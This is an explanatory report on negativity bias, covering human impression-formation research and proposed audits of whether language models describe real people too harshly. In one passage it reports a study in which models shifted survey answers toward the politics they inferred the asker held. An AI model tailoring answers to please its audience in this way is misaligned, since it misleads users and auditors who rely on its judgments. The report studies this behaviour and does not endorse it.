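# Do Language Models Show Negativity Bias When Describing Real People?

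## What negativity bias is in people's judgments of others

Negativity bias is the tendency to give negative information more influence than equally strong positive information, beyond what the evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, most closely in how people form impressions of strangers from a few facts. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do something similar when a user asks who a person is or whether that person deserves trust. No study appears to have given a model matched good and bad facts about named living people and measured how much each fact affected its judgment. The existing evidence is more indirect, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what the bias looks like in humans.

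An imaginary surgeon has operated for twenty-two years, her patients do slightly better than average, and she trained many of the younger surgeons in her region. In her ninth year, the medical board sanctioned her for altering a patient's notes. A hospital administrator asks an AI assistant for a paragraph about her. The assistant might fairly mention the sanction in one sentence near the end, or open with it if the administrator wants to know whether she owns up to mistakes. To tell whether either version is biased, we need some idea of how much the sanction reveals about her, and much of the research on negativity bias in people is a debate about how much negative information reveals about a person.

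A language model acquires its habits in two main stages. In the first, developers train a neural network to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the words that actually came next get a higher probability. The result is a base model. Given the opening of a sentence about a surgeon, it continues the way such sentences tend to go, and it has not been trained to be fair or even useful. The second stage is preference tuning. Human raters, or AI models standing in for them, compare several answers to the same request and pick the best, and further training makes similar answers more likely. (Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but this has less to do with describing people.) A bias for or against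 the people described could come from the text, if people write about each other that way, or from the raters, if they reward it.

### Averaging the facts

The simplest account of how people combine facts about someone is an average. The American psychologist Norman Anderson developed it in the 1960s. Each fact has a value, which is how favourable it is on some scale, and a weight, which is how far that single fact moves the overall verdict:

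impression = sum(weight × value) / sum(weights)

The sign of the value is the fact's valence, positive if it speaks for the person and negative if it speaks against them.

Suppose the surgeon's profile holds three good facts worth +2 each and one bad fact, the sanction, worth −2. With equal weights, the impression is (2 + 2 + 2 − 2) / 4 = +1, which is mildly favourable. If the bad fact instead has a weight of 3 and the others keep a weight of 1, the weighted sum is 2 + 2 + 2 − 6 = 0, and the impression is neutral. The facts and their values are the same, so the change comes entirely from the extra weight on the sanction. This is negativity bias if nothing about the sanction justifies that weight.

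Enough good facts can still outweigh a bad one. Twenty facts at +2 and the same heavily weighted sanction average 34/23, or about +1.5, compared with about +1.8 under equal weights. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001), the most cited review of the subject, argues that bad outweighs good when the amounts are equal, but predicts that many good events will overcome a single bad one.

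Averaging can also lower a judgment in a way that looks like negativity bias but isn't. If someone knows two facts worth +2 about a person and learns a third worth +1, the average drops from 2 to about 1.7, even though every fact is positive and all have equal weight.

Anderson's 1965 experiment was meant to show that people average traits when they judge someone, but the results did not fit a simple average. According to Baumeister and colleagues, he chose good and bad traits that earlier raters had placed equally far from neutral, then asked participants for their overall impression of a person with those traits. When a description mixed good and bad traits, the impression was worse than their average. People with only bad traits were also rated farther from the midpoint than people with only good ones. Giving bad traits more weight cannot by itself explain this second result, because the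 average of several −2s is −2 whatever the weights. Something else is needed, such as a neutral starting impression that is included in the average. For example, if the starting impression has a value of 0 and a weight of 1, two good traits (+2 each, weight 1) give +1.3, and two bad traits (−2 each, weight 3) give −1.7.

Later studies examined decisions rather than lists of adjectives. In a 1961 study of job interviewers, described by Baumeister and colleagues in their review, Bolster and Springbett counted how much new information it took to reverse an opinion. On average, interviewers who leaned towards hiring switched after 3.8 unfavourable items, while those who leaned towards rejection needed 8.8 favourable items. Baumeister and colleagues point out that hiring a bad employee may cost more than turning away a good one, so some of this gap could be ordinary caution. But that caution gives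 no reason to believe worse things about a candidate, and it doesn't obviously apply to a paragraph that only describes someone.

In 1974, Riskey and Birnbaum concluded that a person's worst deed mostly determines how good others think the person is, and that the impression may stay unfavourable however many good deeds are added. No fixed weight in Anderson's formula gives that result, because enough facts at +2 will always bring the average back up. If they were right, a serious wrong limits how favourable the impression can become, rather than just counting double or triple.

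### Four forms of the bias

In 2001 Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, separated four things that go under the one name.

The first is negative potency, which means that a bad event has more psychological force than a good event of the same objective size. For example, losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. The second is a steeper gradient for bad events. As events get closer in time or space, bad ones gain force faster than good ones. The best evidence for this is a 1948 experiment on rats in an alley. As the rats got nearer, their pull away from an electric shock rose more sharply than their pull towards food.

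The third form, negativity dominance, is the tendency for a combination of good and bad events to seem more negative than the sum of its parts. Suppose that for some person losing $100 is exactly as bad as winning $150 is good. The larger win offsets the greater potency of the loss, so the two events together should cancel out. Negativity dominance would leave the person feeling worse off after both. The fourth form, negative differentiation, means that people have more varied concepts and a richer vocabulary for bad things than for good ones. In written descriptions, this is relevant to tone (how favourable the wording is), which is measured separately from selection (which facts a description keeps) and weight.

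The dollar amounts only illustrate the definitions. Rozin and Royzman admit that in their own unpublished data, plain gains and losses of money did not reliably show the effect, and they call the evidence for steeper gradients minimal. They base most of their case on dominance, which seems like the right choice for judgments of people. They cite older work in which people judged an "irresponsible father" more harshly than someone merely "irresponsible", so the good role made the bad trait worse. They also report that Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis (2000) found no negativity bias when they compared people with only good attributes to people with only bad ones, which conflicts with Anderson's result for unmixed descriptions. The human evidence is therefore most consistent for mixed profiles, such as the surgeon's.

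### When a bad fact deserves more weight

Giving more weight to bad facts about a person may be sound reasoning rather than an error. The psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer, and later John Skowronski and Donal Carlston, argued that bad acts often have more diagnosticity than good ones, meaning that they better separate one kind of person from another.

Honest people hardly ever steal, but dishonest people often act honestly, because most situations offer nothing to gain by cheating. A theft is therefore much stronger evidence about someone's honesty than a returned wallet. The reverse is true of ability. An excellent surgeon can have an operation go badly, but a poor one will seldom complete a very difficult operation by luck, so successes are stronger evidence about ability than failures.

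A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a dishonest person is ten times likelier than an honest one to steal, and an honest person is 1.5 times likelier than a dishonest one to return a lost wallet. If the odds of dishonesty start even and each act is independent evidence, a theft multiplies those odds by 10 and a returned wallet divides them by 1.5. The odds are then about 6.7 to 1 that the person is dishonest, a probability of 87%. This is a strongly negative judgment, reached without any bias. It would take six returned wallets to outweigh the theft.

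The probability also depends on how common dishonesty is to begin with. If only one person in ten is dishonest, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same two acts leave the probability of dishonesty at about 43%. A judge who forgets how common honesty is will be too harsh, even if they weigh each act correctly.

If the example is about skill instead, a difficult success might be ten times as likely from a highly skilled surgeon as from a less skilled one, and a poor outcome 1.5 times as likely from the less skilled one. Starting from even odds, one of each leaves odds of 6.7 to 1 that the surgeon is highly skilled. The reason for the sanction therefore matters a great deal. Decades of good operations would offset a sanction for a surgical error fairly well, but they do little to offset one for altering notes, which bears on her honesty.

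Human judgments follow this pattern fairly well. Skowronski and Carlston found in 1987 that dishonest acts influenced impressions more than honest ones, and intelligent acts more than stupid ones. Rozin and Royzman give an example from Skowronski and Carlston's later work: a person who behaves very intelligently once and stupidly three times still comes across as intelligent. Baumeister and colleagues note that participants in the 1987 studies predicted how someone would act in future, which is a narrower task than saying whether they liked the person.

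A 1992 experiment by Martijn and colleagues tested overall impressions of people who were corrupt or incorruptible and clever or stupid, in every combination. All the combinations except the wholly good one left a worse impression than a simple average would predict, and bad information about ability lowered the impression, as did bad information about morals. Baumeister and colleagues take this as proof that the bias goes beyond diagnosticity. It is decent evidence, but a simple average is a weak standard of comparison, because a judge who weighs diagnostic facts correctly will also depart from it. There is also no right answer to check a general impression against, as there is for a prediction of theft.

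### Doubts about the effect

Corns (2018), in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, thinks the negativity bias hypothesis is ill-formed. She argues that in the claim that bad is stronger than good, "stronger" means whatever a given study measures. Baumeister and colleagues count both slower processing of bad information and faster decisions based on it as signs of strength, so neither result tests the claim. "Bad" is also unclear, since harsh but useful criticism is both unpleasant and beneficial. Corns also argues that rival explanations cover much of the evidence. For example, a lie may shape an impression because it is informative or unexpected, and its negativity may add nothing.

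In the British Psychological Society interview *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, a member of the 2001 review team later defended the general rule, saying that the team had searched hard for cases where good is stronger with all else equal and had found none. But the same review reports that intelligent acts outweigh stupid ones. This is an exception unless "all else equal" also requires the acts to be equally informative, in which case the rule covers much less than the review's title suggests. Corns's objection has less force against a narrow claim, such as that a bad fact moves an overall rating more than a good fact that raters have placed equally far from neutral. An experiment can confirm or refute that claim. The definition used here also requires the extra movement to exceed what the fact's diagnosticity justifies.

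Negativity bias does not always appear when people judge others. In *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017) asked 72 students at Lund University to imagine that they had just moved to a new neighbourhood. The students learned ten things about each of eight neighbours, one item at a time with the neighbours mixed together, and after each item they rated the neighbour on a slider from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The items described ordinary behaviour, such as being the first to help when an old lady fell in the street (warm) or no longer calling a friend who had developed a drinking problem (cold). From first to last, ratings rose by 19.0 points for the mainly warm neighbours and fell by 22.1 for the mainly cold ones, but the difference in size between the two changes could have been due to chance (p = 0.09).

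A second experiment, with 96 students, tested competence. Ratings moved by 18.3 points for competent neighbours and 19.8 for incompetent ones, again with no reliable difference, although competence should have moved them more under the diagnosticity account. In the third experiment, 72 students judged both traits together, and warmth ratings moved more for warm neighbours (18.0 points) than for cold ones (12.9). The slider stayed at each student's last rating as a memory aid, which may have reduced any asymmetry, but the samples were large enough to detect small to medium effects.

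The severity of the behaviour may explain the difference from earlier work. In *Attention and weight in person perception* (1980), Fiske had 126 undergraduates rate how likable they found 16 people on slides, varying both how positive or negative the people's behaviour was and how extreme it was. Baumeister and colleagues report that negative behaviour counted for more, especially when it was extreme. Skowronski and Carlston's materials once included a man who murdered his grandmother. Neighbours who are late for meetings and blame the bus are behaving far less badly, and perhaps the classic asymmetry requires behaviour closer in severity to murder. A medical board's sanction falls somewhere between lateness and murder.

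The order of information also affects judgments, though experiments have found effects in opposite directions. In *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating*, Li, Daunizeau and colleagues (2026) sent people in the UK a few facts a day for six days about a fictional employee and a holiday house. In the second of their two experiments, with 97 participants, the news about one target was all good for two days, then turned bad until there were nine good and nine bad items. The other target went from bad to good. The researchers had predicted that people would stick to their first impression, but participants gave extra weight to information that clashed with it. The swing was stronger when good turned to bad than the reverse, by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment (86 participants) and 0.33 in the better-controlled second one.

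The standard in that study was an ideal observer who counts every good and bad item equally, so a sound inference from a diagnostic moral lapse would register as bias. Most of the employee's bad acts were moral ones, and Li and colleagues allow that diagnosticity may be part of the explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern was about the same in the second experiment for the house, which has no moral character.

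Bellucci and Park (2023), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of biased impression formation in lonely individuals*, found that people tended to hold on to bad first impressions. Their 35 participants played a card game with advisers who sometimes lied. All the advisers were equally honest over the whole game, but some lied more at the start and others later. Participants gave more weight to the lies of the early liars and trusted them less at the end, and this effect was stronger in lonelier participants. Li and colleagues suggest that people hold less firmly to their first view when a day passes between items. That may explain the different results, but the two studies also differ in almost everything else, including whether participants had anything to lose.

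A bad impression can also outlast a good one even when people weigh good and bad information equally. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, shows that this can happen because people tend to keep seeing those they like and avoid those they don't. They therefore learn more about someone they wrongly like and correct the mistake, but a mistaken bad impression persists because they stop meeting the person.

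### The positivity offset

Negativity bias has a counterpart that John Cacioppo and his collaborators called the positivity offset. When people have little information, or only weak information, they treat a neutral thing as slightly good. In Rozin and Royzman's description of the two tendencies, responses to good things start out stronger, but responses to bad things grow faster and overtake them as the events become more serious. Since good events are far more common than bad ones, it is sensible to assume the best while watching for danger.

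The offset may also explain a puzzle in the Lund experiments. In the first, after the ratings, students estimated how likely each neighbour was to act warmly or coldly in future. For warm neighbours, they put warm acts at 67% and cold acts at 32%, a gap of 35 points. For cold neighbours, they put warm acts at 46% and cold acts at 56%, a gap of 10.5 points in the other direction. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that warm behaviour influenced the predictions more. But across all the neighbours, students rated warm acts about 12 points likelier than cold ones, and the two gaps differ from that figure by about 23 points in opposite directions. Warm and cold histories may have moved the predictions equally, from a starting point that already favoured warmth.

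This complicates any test, because a judge can start out too kind and still overreact to a bad fact, and the two errors can offset each other in a single overall score.

### What each account predicts for a model

Baumeister and colleagues explain the human bias by evolution. Overlooking a danger even once can kill an animal, while overlooking a pleasure does it little harm. Language models did not evolve under this pressure, so if one weighs bad facts too heavily, the bias came from human writing, from raters, or from something in the training method. The accounts above lead to different expectations about when the bias would appear.

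If a model has simply learned to give bad facts more weight, the surgeon's sanction should pull its verdict below the average of the facts whether the board punished a lie or a surgical error. On the diagnosticity account, altered notes should count heavily against her honesty, while a single error should barely change the assessment of her skill if she has a long record of good work. A model could plausibly learn to make this distinction from text prediction, because writing about people contains a lot of information about which acts go with which kinds of person. Such a model could write a harsh paragraph without being biased, provided it correctly estimated how likely different kinds of people are to commit those acts.

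Negativity dominance would appear only in profiles that mix good and bad facts, so an experimenter who compared wholly flattering descriptions with wholly damning ones might find no asymmetry and miss it. If extremity is what counts, a late tax return should make no difference and a fraud conviction a large one, out of proportion to their ratings. The experiments on order suggest a test that presents the same facts in different orders. The sanction would be most damaging after the twenty good years if there is a contrast effect, and at the start of the profile if first impressions matter most. Denrell's mechanism depends on avoiding the surgeon, which a model reading a fixed profile cannot do, but it could still affect the model through the writing of people who did.

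A positivity offset would make a model describe someone it knows almost nothing about as mildly admirable. One could also argue that models should lean positive in general because good facts resemble one another. Either tendency could make a model describe the surgeon more warmly than her record supports, even if it gives the sanction too much weight.

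## How to measure whether a description of someone is too negative

A reader may find a model's paragraph about the surgeon too harsh because of its wording, because it leaves out most of her achievements, or because the reader disagrees with its verdict. A description can be fair in one of these respects and unfair in another. Judging each one also requires a baseline for how negative the description should have been.

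### What an audit can count

Tone is the easiest thing to measure. A person or a program labels a text as positive, neutral or negative, and the auditor compares that label with the source's label. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, along with summaries of them written by four small or older models. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases.

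That percentage counts changes in both directions. For GPT-3.5's news summaries the total was 24.8%, which the detailed figures split into 10.6% that became more negative than the interview and 14.2% that became more positive. For its review summaries the two directions nearly cancel (8.1% and 7.9%). A labeller that makes random mistakes will also produce changes in both directions, so the difference between them is better evidence of a slant than the total. Here the difference was small, and in the news summaries it was towards the positive.

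A description can be unfair in which facts it selects even when its tone is neutral. Suppose the surgeon's file holds 8 good facts and 4 bad ones, and the model's description includes 4 of the good facts (50%) and 3 of the bad ones (75%). Bad facts then make up 43% of the description, compared with 33% of the file. If every sentence is as neutral as "The board sanctioned her in her ninth year", a tone classifier would not detect this imbalance.

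One such description proves little, though, because a model that picked seven of the twelve facts at random would keep three or more bad ones about 42% of the time. If descriptions of 50 files like this one also averaged three bad facts out of seven, that average would be more than five standard errors above the one expected from random selection.

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds this distinction into two measures. One model splits a summary into single-fact sentences, and another estimates the probability that each source text implies each sentence. Averaging these estimates separately for positive and negative sources shows how well the summary covers each kind. The first measure, Equal Coverage, uses the size of the coverage gap in each summary and ignores its direction. A system that leans negative almost every time can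 therefore get the same score as one that leans each way equally often. The second, Coverage Parity, keeps the direction when averaging over the whole collection, so it reveals the first system's negative lean.

Coverage also accounts for repeated facts. Suppose the four good facts that the surgeon's description dropped only repeat the ones it kept, because several former trainees praised her teaching in different words. The description then covers all of the good material and 75% of the bad, so it is, if anything, too kind. The simple retention count made the same description look too negative, so an auditor has to decide what counts as one fact before counting.

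A description could keep all twelve facts and still end with the conclusion that nobody should hire her. To measure weight, an auditor needs a verdict, such as a rating or a decision. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) compared models' decisions with their summaries. They took 70 short texts, each containing a request and balanced arguments for and against it, and varied the age, gender and background of the person concerned. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favoured women, younger people and some backgrounds, including African-American, when deciding on the requests. The same models also summarised the texts. As part of the check for bias in the summaries, Huijzer and Chen masked every word that revealed the person's group and had a model decide again from the summary alone. They found little sign of bias apart from an age effect for GPT-3.5 in English, so an audit of the summaries alone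 would have found little wrong with either model.

Some facts are neither good nor bad until someone interprets them. For example, a surgeon may have left a hospital two months before an inspection. A model can report just that, or it can write that she "got out ahead of" the inspection. An auditor can collect many such facts and count how often the model interprets them for or against the person. An even split isn't necessarily right, because the correct split depends on how often surgeons who leave at such times have something to hide. The auditor must count both directions, since some models avoid the middle. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on medical cases and found a tendency to push middling levels of urgency towards the extremes.

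Finally, a description can be false. The usual check is to split it into single claims and compare each with the record. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) checked a book about her own life in a similar way, scene by scene. The book had an entry for each of 366 days, which a chatbot had drafted from a template, two sample days and a quotation for each day. Her records corroborated a scene in only 12 entries and contradicted claims in 19. The most common failure was an invented scene involving real people and employers. Renze did not count how many of the inventions flattered her, which an audit of negativity would need to do.

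It is hard to tell whether a model's errors lean positive or negative, because some false claims are easier to disprove than others. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) sampled about ten claims from each article they audited in *LLMPEDIA*, an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million model-written pages, and they warn that a claim with insufficient evidence is not necessarily false. A checker can often refute an invented conviction from court records, but an invented act of kindness will usually be marked "unverified". A count of proven errors could therefore look negative even if the model had invented more good claims than bad ones. Bias can also appear in a model's errors without appearing in its choice of what to include. Huijzer and Chen cite earlier work by Steen and Markert in which models' selection of content was mostly neutral and the bias was in what they made up.

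### The choice of baseline

The cleanest baseline is a file about an invented person, with equal numbers of good and bad facts of equal weight. The auditor knows every fact about the person, and a fair summary keeps the good and bad in proportion. This method assumes that someone can judge when a good fact and a bad fact have equal weight, and that models treat invented people like real ones. An even balance is also a poor guide to how real people should be described. If a man ran a fraud that cost thousands of people their savings and also coached a children's football team for years, a description that gave half its length to the football would be far too kind.

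An encyclopedia article provides a baseline for describing a real person, if its editors balanced the favourable and unfavourable facts correctly. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four models rate articles about 1,394 members of government in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. By their ratings, 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles and 39% of the Grokipedia articles were biased, more often in the politician's favour than against. If that is right, a fair description of a politician will look slightly negative compared with Wikipedia. But each model rated an article without a separate set of facts to check it against, so it is hard to tell whether a favourable article flatters the politician or accurately reports a good record.

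The definition of neutrality in that study comes from Wikipedia's policy, and it works better for serious wrongdoing than the balanced file does. The policy requires an even tone, no judgemental language, and significant viewpoints presented in proportion. An article about the fraudster could be neutral in every sentence and still be mostly about the fraud.

Many people who have no encyclopedia article do have press coverage, but journalists have more reason to report one scandal than twenty years of routine operations. A model that copied the proportions of press coverage would therefore pass the audit and still be unfair to the surgeon. For someone who made the news only because of a crime, press coverage leaves out nearly everything else about them.

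Auditors can also compare models with human writers. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, did this for news summaries and measured framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission. Across 27 summarisation models, the summaries often contained more framing than the human-written ones. This comparison helps auditors find out whether a model adds its own slant, but it cannot reveal a bias that the model shares with the writers. That limit matters because people's own negativity bias is the reason for suspecting models of one. The comparison also depends on genre, since an obituary and a court report would provide very different baselines for describing the same surgeon.

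Experts who know the whole record can judge how much a serious wrong ought to count, so their judgment is probably the best baseline for people like the fraudster. But it is hard to get them to agree. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) describes a much easier task, in which three people read eight short product reviews and chose the fairer of two summaries. Their agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts may also have the bias the audit is meant to detect. The invented file seems better for the narrower question of whether bad facts get too much weight, because the auditor controls the facts.

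### Audit designs

In the simplest design for real people, a model answers an open question such as "Who is this person?", and then a model rates how favourable the answer is. Buyl and colleagues used this design to audit descriptions of 3,991 political figures. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) object in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* that a model used as the rater may compound the biases of the model that wrote the description. The rating also combines the person's actual record with the model's tone and choice of facts, so a low score for a convicted politician could come from any of the three.

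An auditor can avoid this by changing only the name in a text and attributing any difference in the output to the name. Elbouanani and colleagues used invented names as a control for those of real politicians. Swapping names is good at finding favouritism between people, but it cannot detect negativity that applies to everyone, such as a model giving every sanction three times its proper weight, whoever received it.

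To find that kind of bias, an auditor has to change the facts. The auditor can write two files that are identical except for one line, in which the person either returns an overpayment or keeps it. The difference between the verdicts combines the effects of the good line and the bad line, so it doesn't show which had the larger effect. A third file with a neutral line in the same place lets the auditor measure each effect separately.

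*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) uses this three-way comparison. The experimenters placed short stories in a model's prompt, made one, two or three of them good or bad instead of neutral, and measured how the odds of the model choosing a moral action changed. For the model Gemma 2 9B, good stories raised the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by 1.04, while bad stories lowered them by 0.61, which could be due to chance. Without the neutral version, the experimenters would have known only the difference of 1.65 between the good and bad versions. The good stories had the stronger influence here, but the experiment measured the model's own conduct, not its judgment of a person.

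An auditor with enough files can estimate the weight of every fact at once. Each file contains a different combination of facts, and a model gives a verdict on each file. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the verdicts. *JudgeProfile* (2026) uses this method on models that grade other models' answers. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to being correct, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. If graders' weights vary this much within one family of models, a finding about how one model weighs facts about people may not hold for another.

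A regression that only adds up separate effects can miss how facts combine. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) tested models as stand-ins for human participants who choose between profiles with several attributes. The models matched people fairly well on individual attributes, but not consistently on whole profiles. Negativity dominance is a claim about how good and bad facts combine, so a regression that tests for it needs interaction terms between them.

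*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test of weight. The researchers gave ten frontier models pairs of unnamed people, each described by one act, and asked which person was morally better. They used the models' choices to calculate an Elo rating for each of 229 acts, the same kind of rating that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. They then described people by two acts each, using 160 combinations, and asked the same question. The sum of the ratings of a person's two acts explained 73% of the variation in how the models ranked people.

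People with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong ranked 35 Elo points above people with two minor virtues, although the ratings of their acts added up to almost the same total. Under the usual Elo formula, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of direct comparisons. All ten models showed this effect, which is the opposite of what negativity dominance would predict. People with two minor wrongs also ranked above people with one extreme wrong and one minor virtue, though those totals were less well matched. So the models may give extra weight to extreme acts, whether good or bad.

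The experiment tests how acts combine, but not whether a single bad act counts for too much. Each act's rating comes from the model's own choices, so if a model treated every wrong as worse than it is, the ratings would include that negativity bias, and their totals would still predict the model's judgments well. Zhang and colleagues also point out that two acts are too few to distinguish adding from averaging, and that a forced choice doesn't allow a tie.

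### When the rater is the problem

Auditors often use a language model as the rater because it is cheap, but they can then mistake the model's rating habits for bias in the text. In the Grokipedia study, DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles as neutral. Claude rated only 25% as neutral, 55.1% as biased in the politician's favour and 19.8% as biased against. An auditor using only Claude would have reported far more bias, most of it favourable, than one using only DeepSeek.

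The answer format also affects how negative a model's judgments are. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o, judge 213 news headlines while role-playing survey respondents. On a scale from 1 to 6, 39.9% of the judgments fell on the positive side. When the models had to choose between positive and negative, using the arbitrary labels K and L, only 24.6% were positive. For 210 statements about values, support fell from 74.5% on a scale to 60.7% with a yes-or-no answer.

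Eight people had rated each headline, so Lu and colleagues could check which format was closer to human judgment. The binary answers were too negative. The answers on the scale showed no systematic bias, but the uncertainty was large enough that a moderate slant in either direction would fit the data. The models also tended to answer "no", whether it meant positive or negative. They classified 23.2% of the headlines as positive when "yes" meant positive, and 59.3% when "no" did.

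Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, measured this preference by asking each question in two formats, once for a yes or no and once with the two possible answers written out as options. For each format, they subtracted the model's accuracy on questions where the true answer was "yes" from its accuracy where the true answer was "no". Their bias score is half the difference between the two results. For example, a model might score 80% on "no" questions and 60% on "yes" questions in the yes-no format, a gap of 20 points, and 72% and 68% with written-out options, a gap of 4. Its bias score would be 8 points.

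The preference was strongest on questions the models lacked the knowledge to answer, where the score was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Supplying a relevant text reduced it, as did allowing "I don't know" in most cases, but prompting the model to reason step by step usually made it worse. This complicates audits of little-known people, because a model that has no information about a surgeon may answer "no" both when asked whether she is honest and when asked whether she has ever faced a sanction. The first answer would look like negativity bias and the second like generosity, though both could come from the same tendency to answer "no".

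A model's answers also depend on who appears to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models survey questions and changed only how the asker was introduced. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%. The rise was smaller than the fall partly because the share had less room to increase.

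The models assumed an audience even when the asker gave no introduction. When asked to describe the likely asker, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their replies, and on the most partisan questions they predicted 75% of the time that this person wanted the Democratic answer. Introducing the asker as an academic auditor changed almost nothing, which is consistent with the models having already assumed such an asker. The study concerns political opinions, so it is only suggestive about descriptions of people. Still, a model might well describe the surgeon carefully for someone it takes to be a researcher and more harshly for a colleague who resents her.

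### A test that would answer the question

A direct test would need real people, but researchers shouldn't invent crimes for living people. They could instead recruit volunteers whose records they can document and who are obscure enough that the models have no information about them. Each volunteer's file would contain only true facts, and the researchers would vary which ones it included. A second set of files would describe invented people, so the researchers could write a good, a neutral or a bad version of any fact. Putting invented names on some volunteers' files would show whether the models treat real people differently.

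The next step is to match the good and bad facts for severity, but having the tested model rate them is risky. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. When the models rated each outcome separately, eight of nine assistant models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated small gains at 76% of the maximum and small losses at 19%. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in one list, the asymmetry disappeared in one and slightly reversed in the other. If models rate facts about people the same way, a researcher who used separate ratings would pair each good fact with a more serious bad fact, and would then mistake the effect of that mismatch for negativity bias. It would be safer to have people rate all the facts in one mixed list.

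An act's severity differs from its diagnosticity, which is how much the act reveals about someone's character, so a separate group should estimate how likely honest and dishonest people are to do each thing. Bad characters may be easier to recognise in general. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), classifiers that inferred moral character from behaviour were right 43.0% of the time for evil characters and 30.5% for good ones. The simplest control is to pair equally informative good and bad facts, such as a good act that honest people are three times as likely to do and a bad act that dishonest people are three times as likely to do. If the bad act still changes the verdict more, diagnosticity can't explain the difference.

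Order and length are easier to control. Each fact should appear equally often at the start, middle and end of the file, and its good, neutral and bad versions should be about the same length. Samanta and colleagues asked for a judgment after every new piece of evidence, which would show when the verdict changes. They also rotated the positions of the answer options so that a preference for option A would cancel out. Their results also give a reason to include mirror-image files, one mostly bad and one mostly good. When shown a series of flips from a biased coin, the larger models they tested often became too confident about the next flip, even though heads and tails are neither good nor bad. A model like that would be too harsh on someone with a mostly bad record and too generous to someone with a mostly good one, so anyone who tested it only on bad records would mistake overconfidence for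 negativity.

In the main condition, the model should only read the file, because Samanta and colleagues found that models favoured the user when they discussed a social conflict rather than just reading about it. Other conditions could introduce the asker as a friend, a rival or an employer. The model would then write a description of fixed length, rate the person on a continuous scale, and estimate the probability that the person would act honestly in a new situation. The description would show which facts the model kept and how it worded them, and the rating and probability would show how much weight it gave each fact.

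The probability is especially useful because it has a correct answer, given the estimates of diagnosticity. In the earlier example, the theft (a factor of 10) should move a sound judge's estimate about 5.7 times as far on a logarithmic scale as the returned wallet (a factor of 1.5). If the theft moved a model's estimate only three times as far as the wallet, the model would be giving too little weight to the theft, too much to the wallet, or both, even though it would look strongly negative if we compared only the sizes of the two effects.

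## Experiments on retelling, summarising and judging

Existing experiments cover parts of that test. In some, a model retells or summarises a text, and in others it makes a judgement. The retelling experiments use a method that psychologists had already used on people.

### Retelling a story

In a transmission chain, as in the game of telephone, one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. In 2017, Bebbington and colleagues ran such chains with a story about a girl flying to Australia, and bad events survived better than good ones. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave the same story to the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it to shorten the story, then to shorten its own summary twice more. They ran five chains and recorded which of the original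 events remained at each step.

Over the three steps, the share of bad events that survived was about 12 percentage points higher than the share of good ones (β = 0.117). The events include the girl sitting near a man with a nasty cold (bad) and being moved to business class (good). Neither reveals anything about her character, so the result is evidence about which events a model keeps, and only indirectly about how it would describe a person.

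The story's ambiguous details are more relevant to this report's question. At one point the girl sees a man take an old woman's bag, and he could be helping her or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly resolved such details in the negative direction (β = 0.183), as people had done, and so treated the man as a thief although the story never accuses him of anything. Most men who pick up an old woman's bag are presumably helping her, so this is hard to defend as an estimate of how people behave. It is easier to defend as a reading of a story, because a narrator who mentions the bag may be hinting at a theft. A model that interpreted a personnel file the same way would be making a mistake, because the details in such a file aren't there to build suspense.

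Another of the five experiments used product reports instead of a story. ChatGPT received statements about a new running shoe and had to help a friend who wanted to buy a pair. It kept warnings of danger, such as a strap that can cause sprained ankles, far more often than other statements (β = 0.523). Merely negative statements, such as a fabric that may smell, had an advantage of only 0.070 over neutral ones. Most of the effect therefore came from warnings of danger, which are arguably what the friend needs. The comparison also included no positive statements, so ChatGPT may have kept negative statements slightly more often only because neutral ones are dull.

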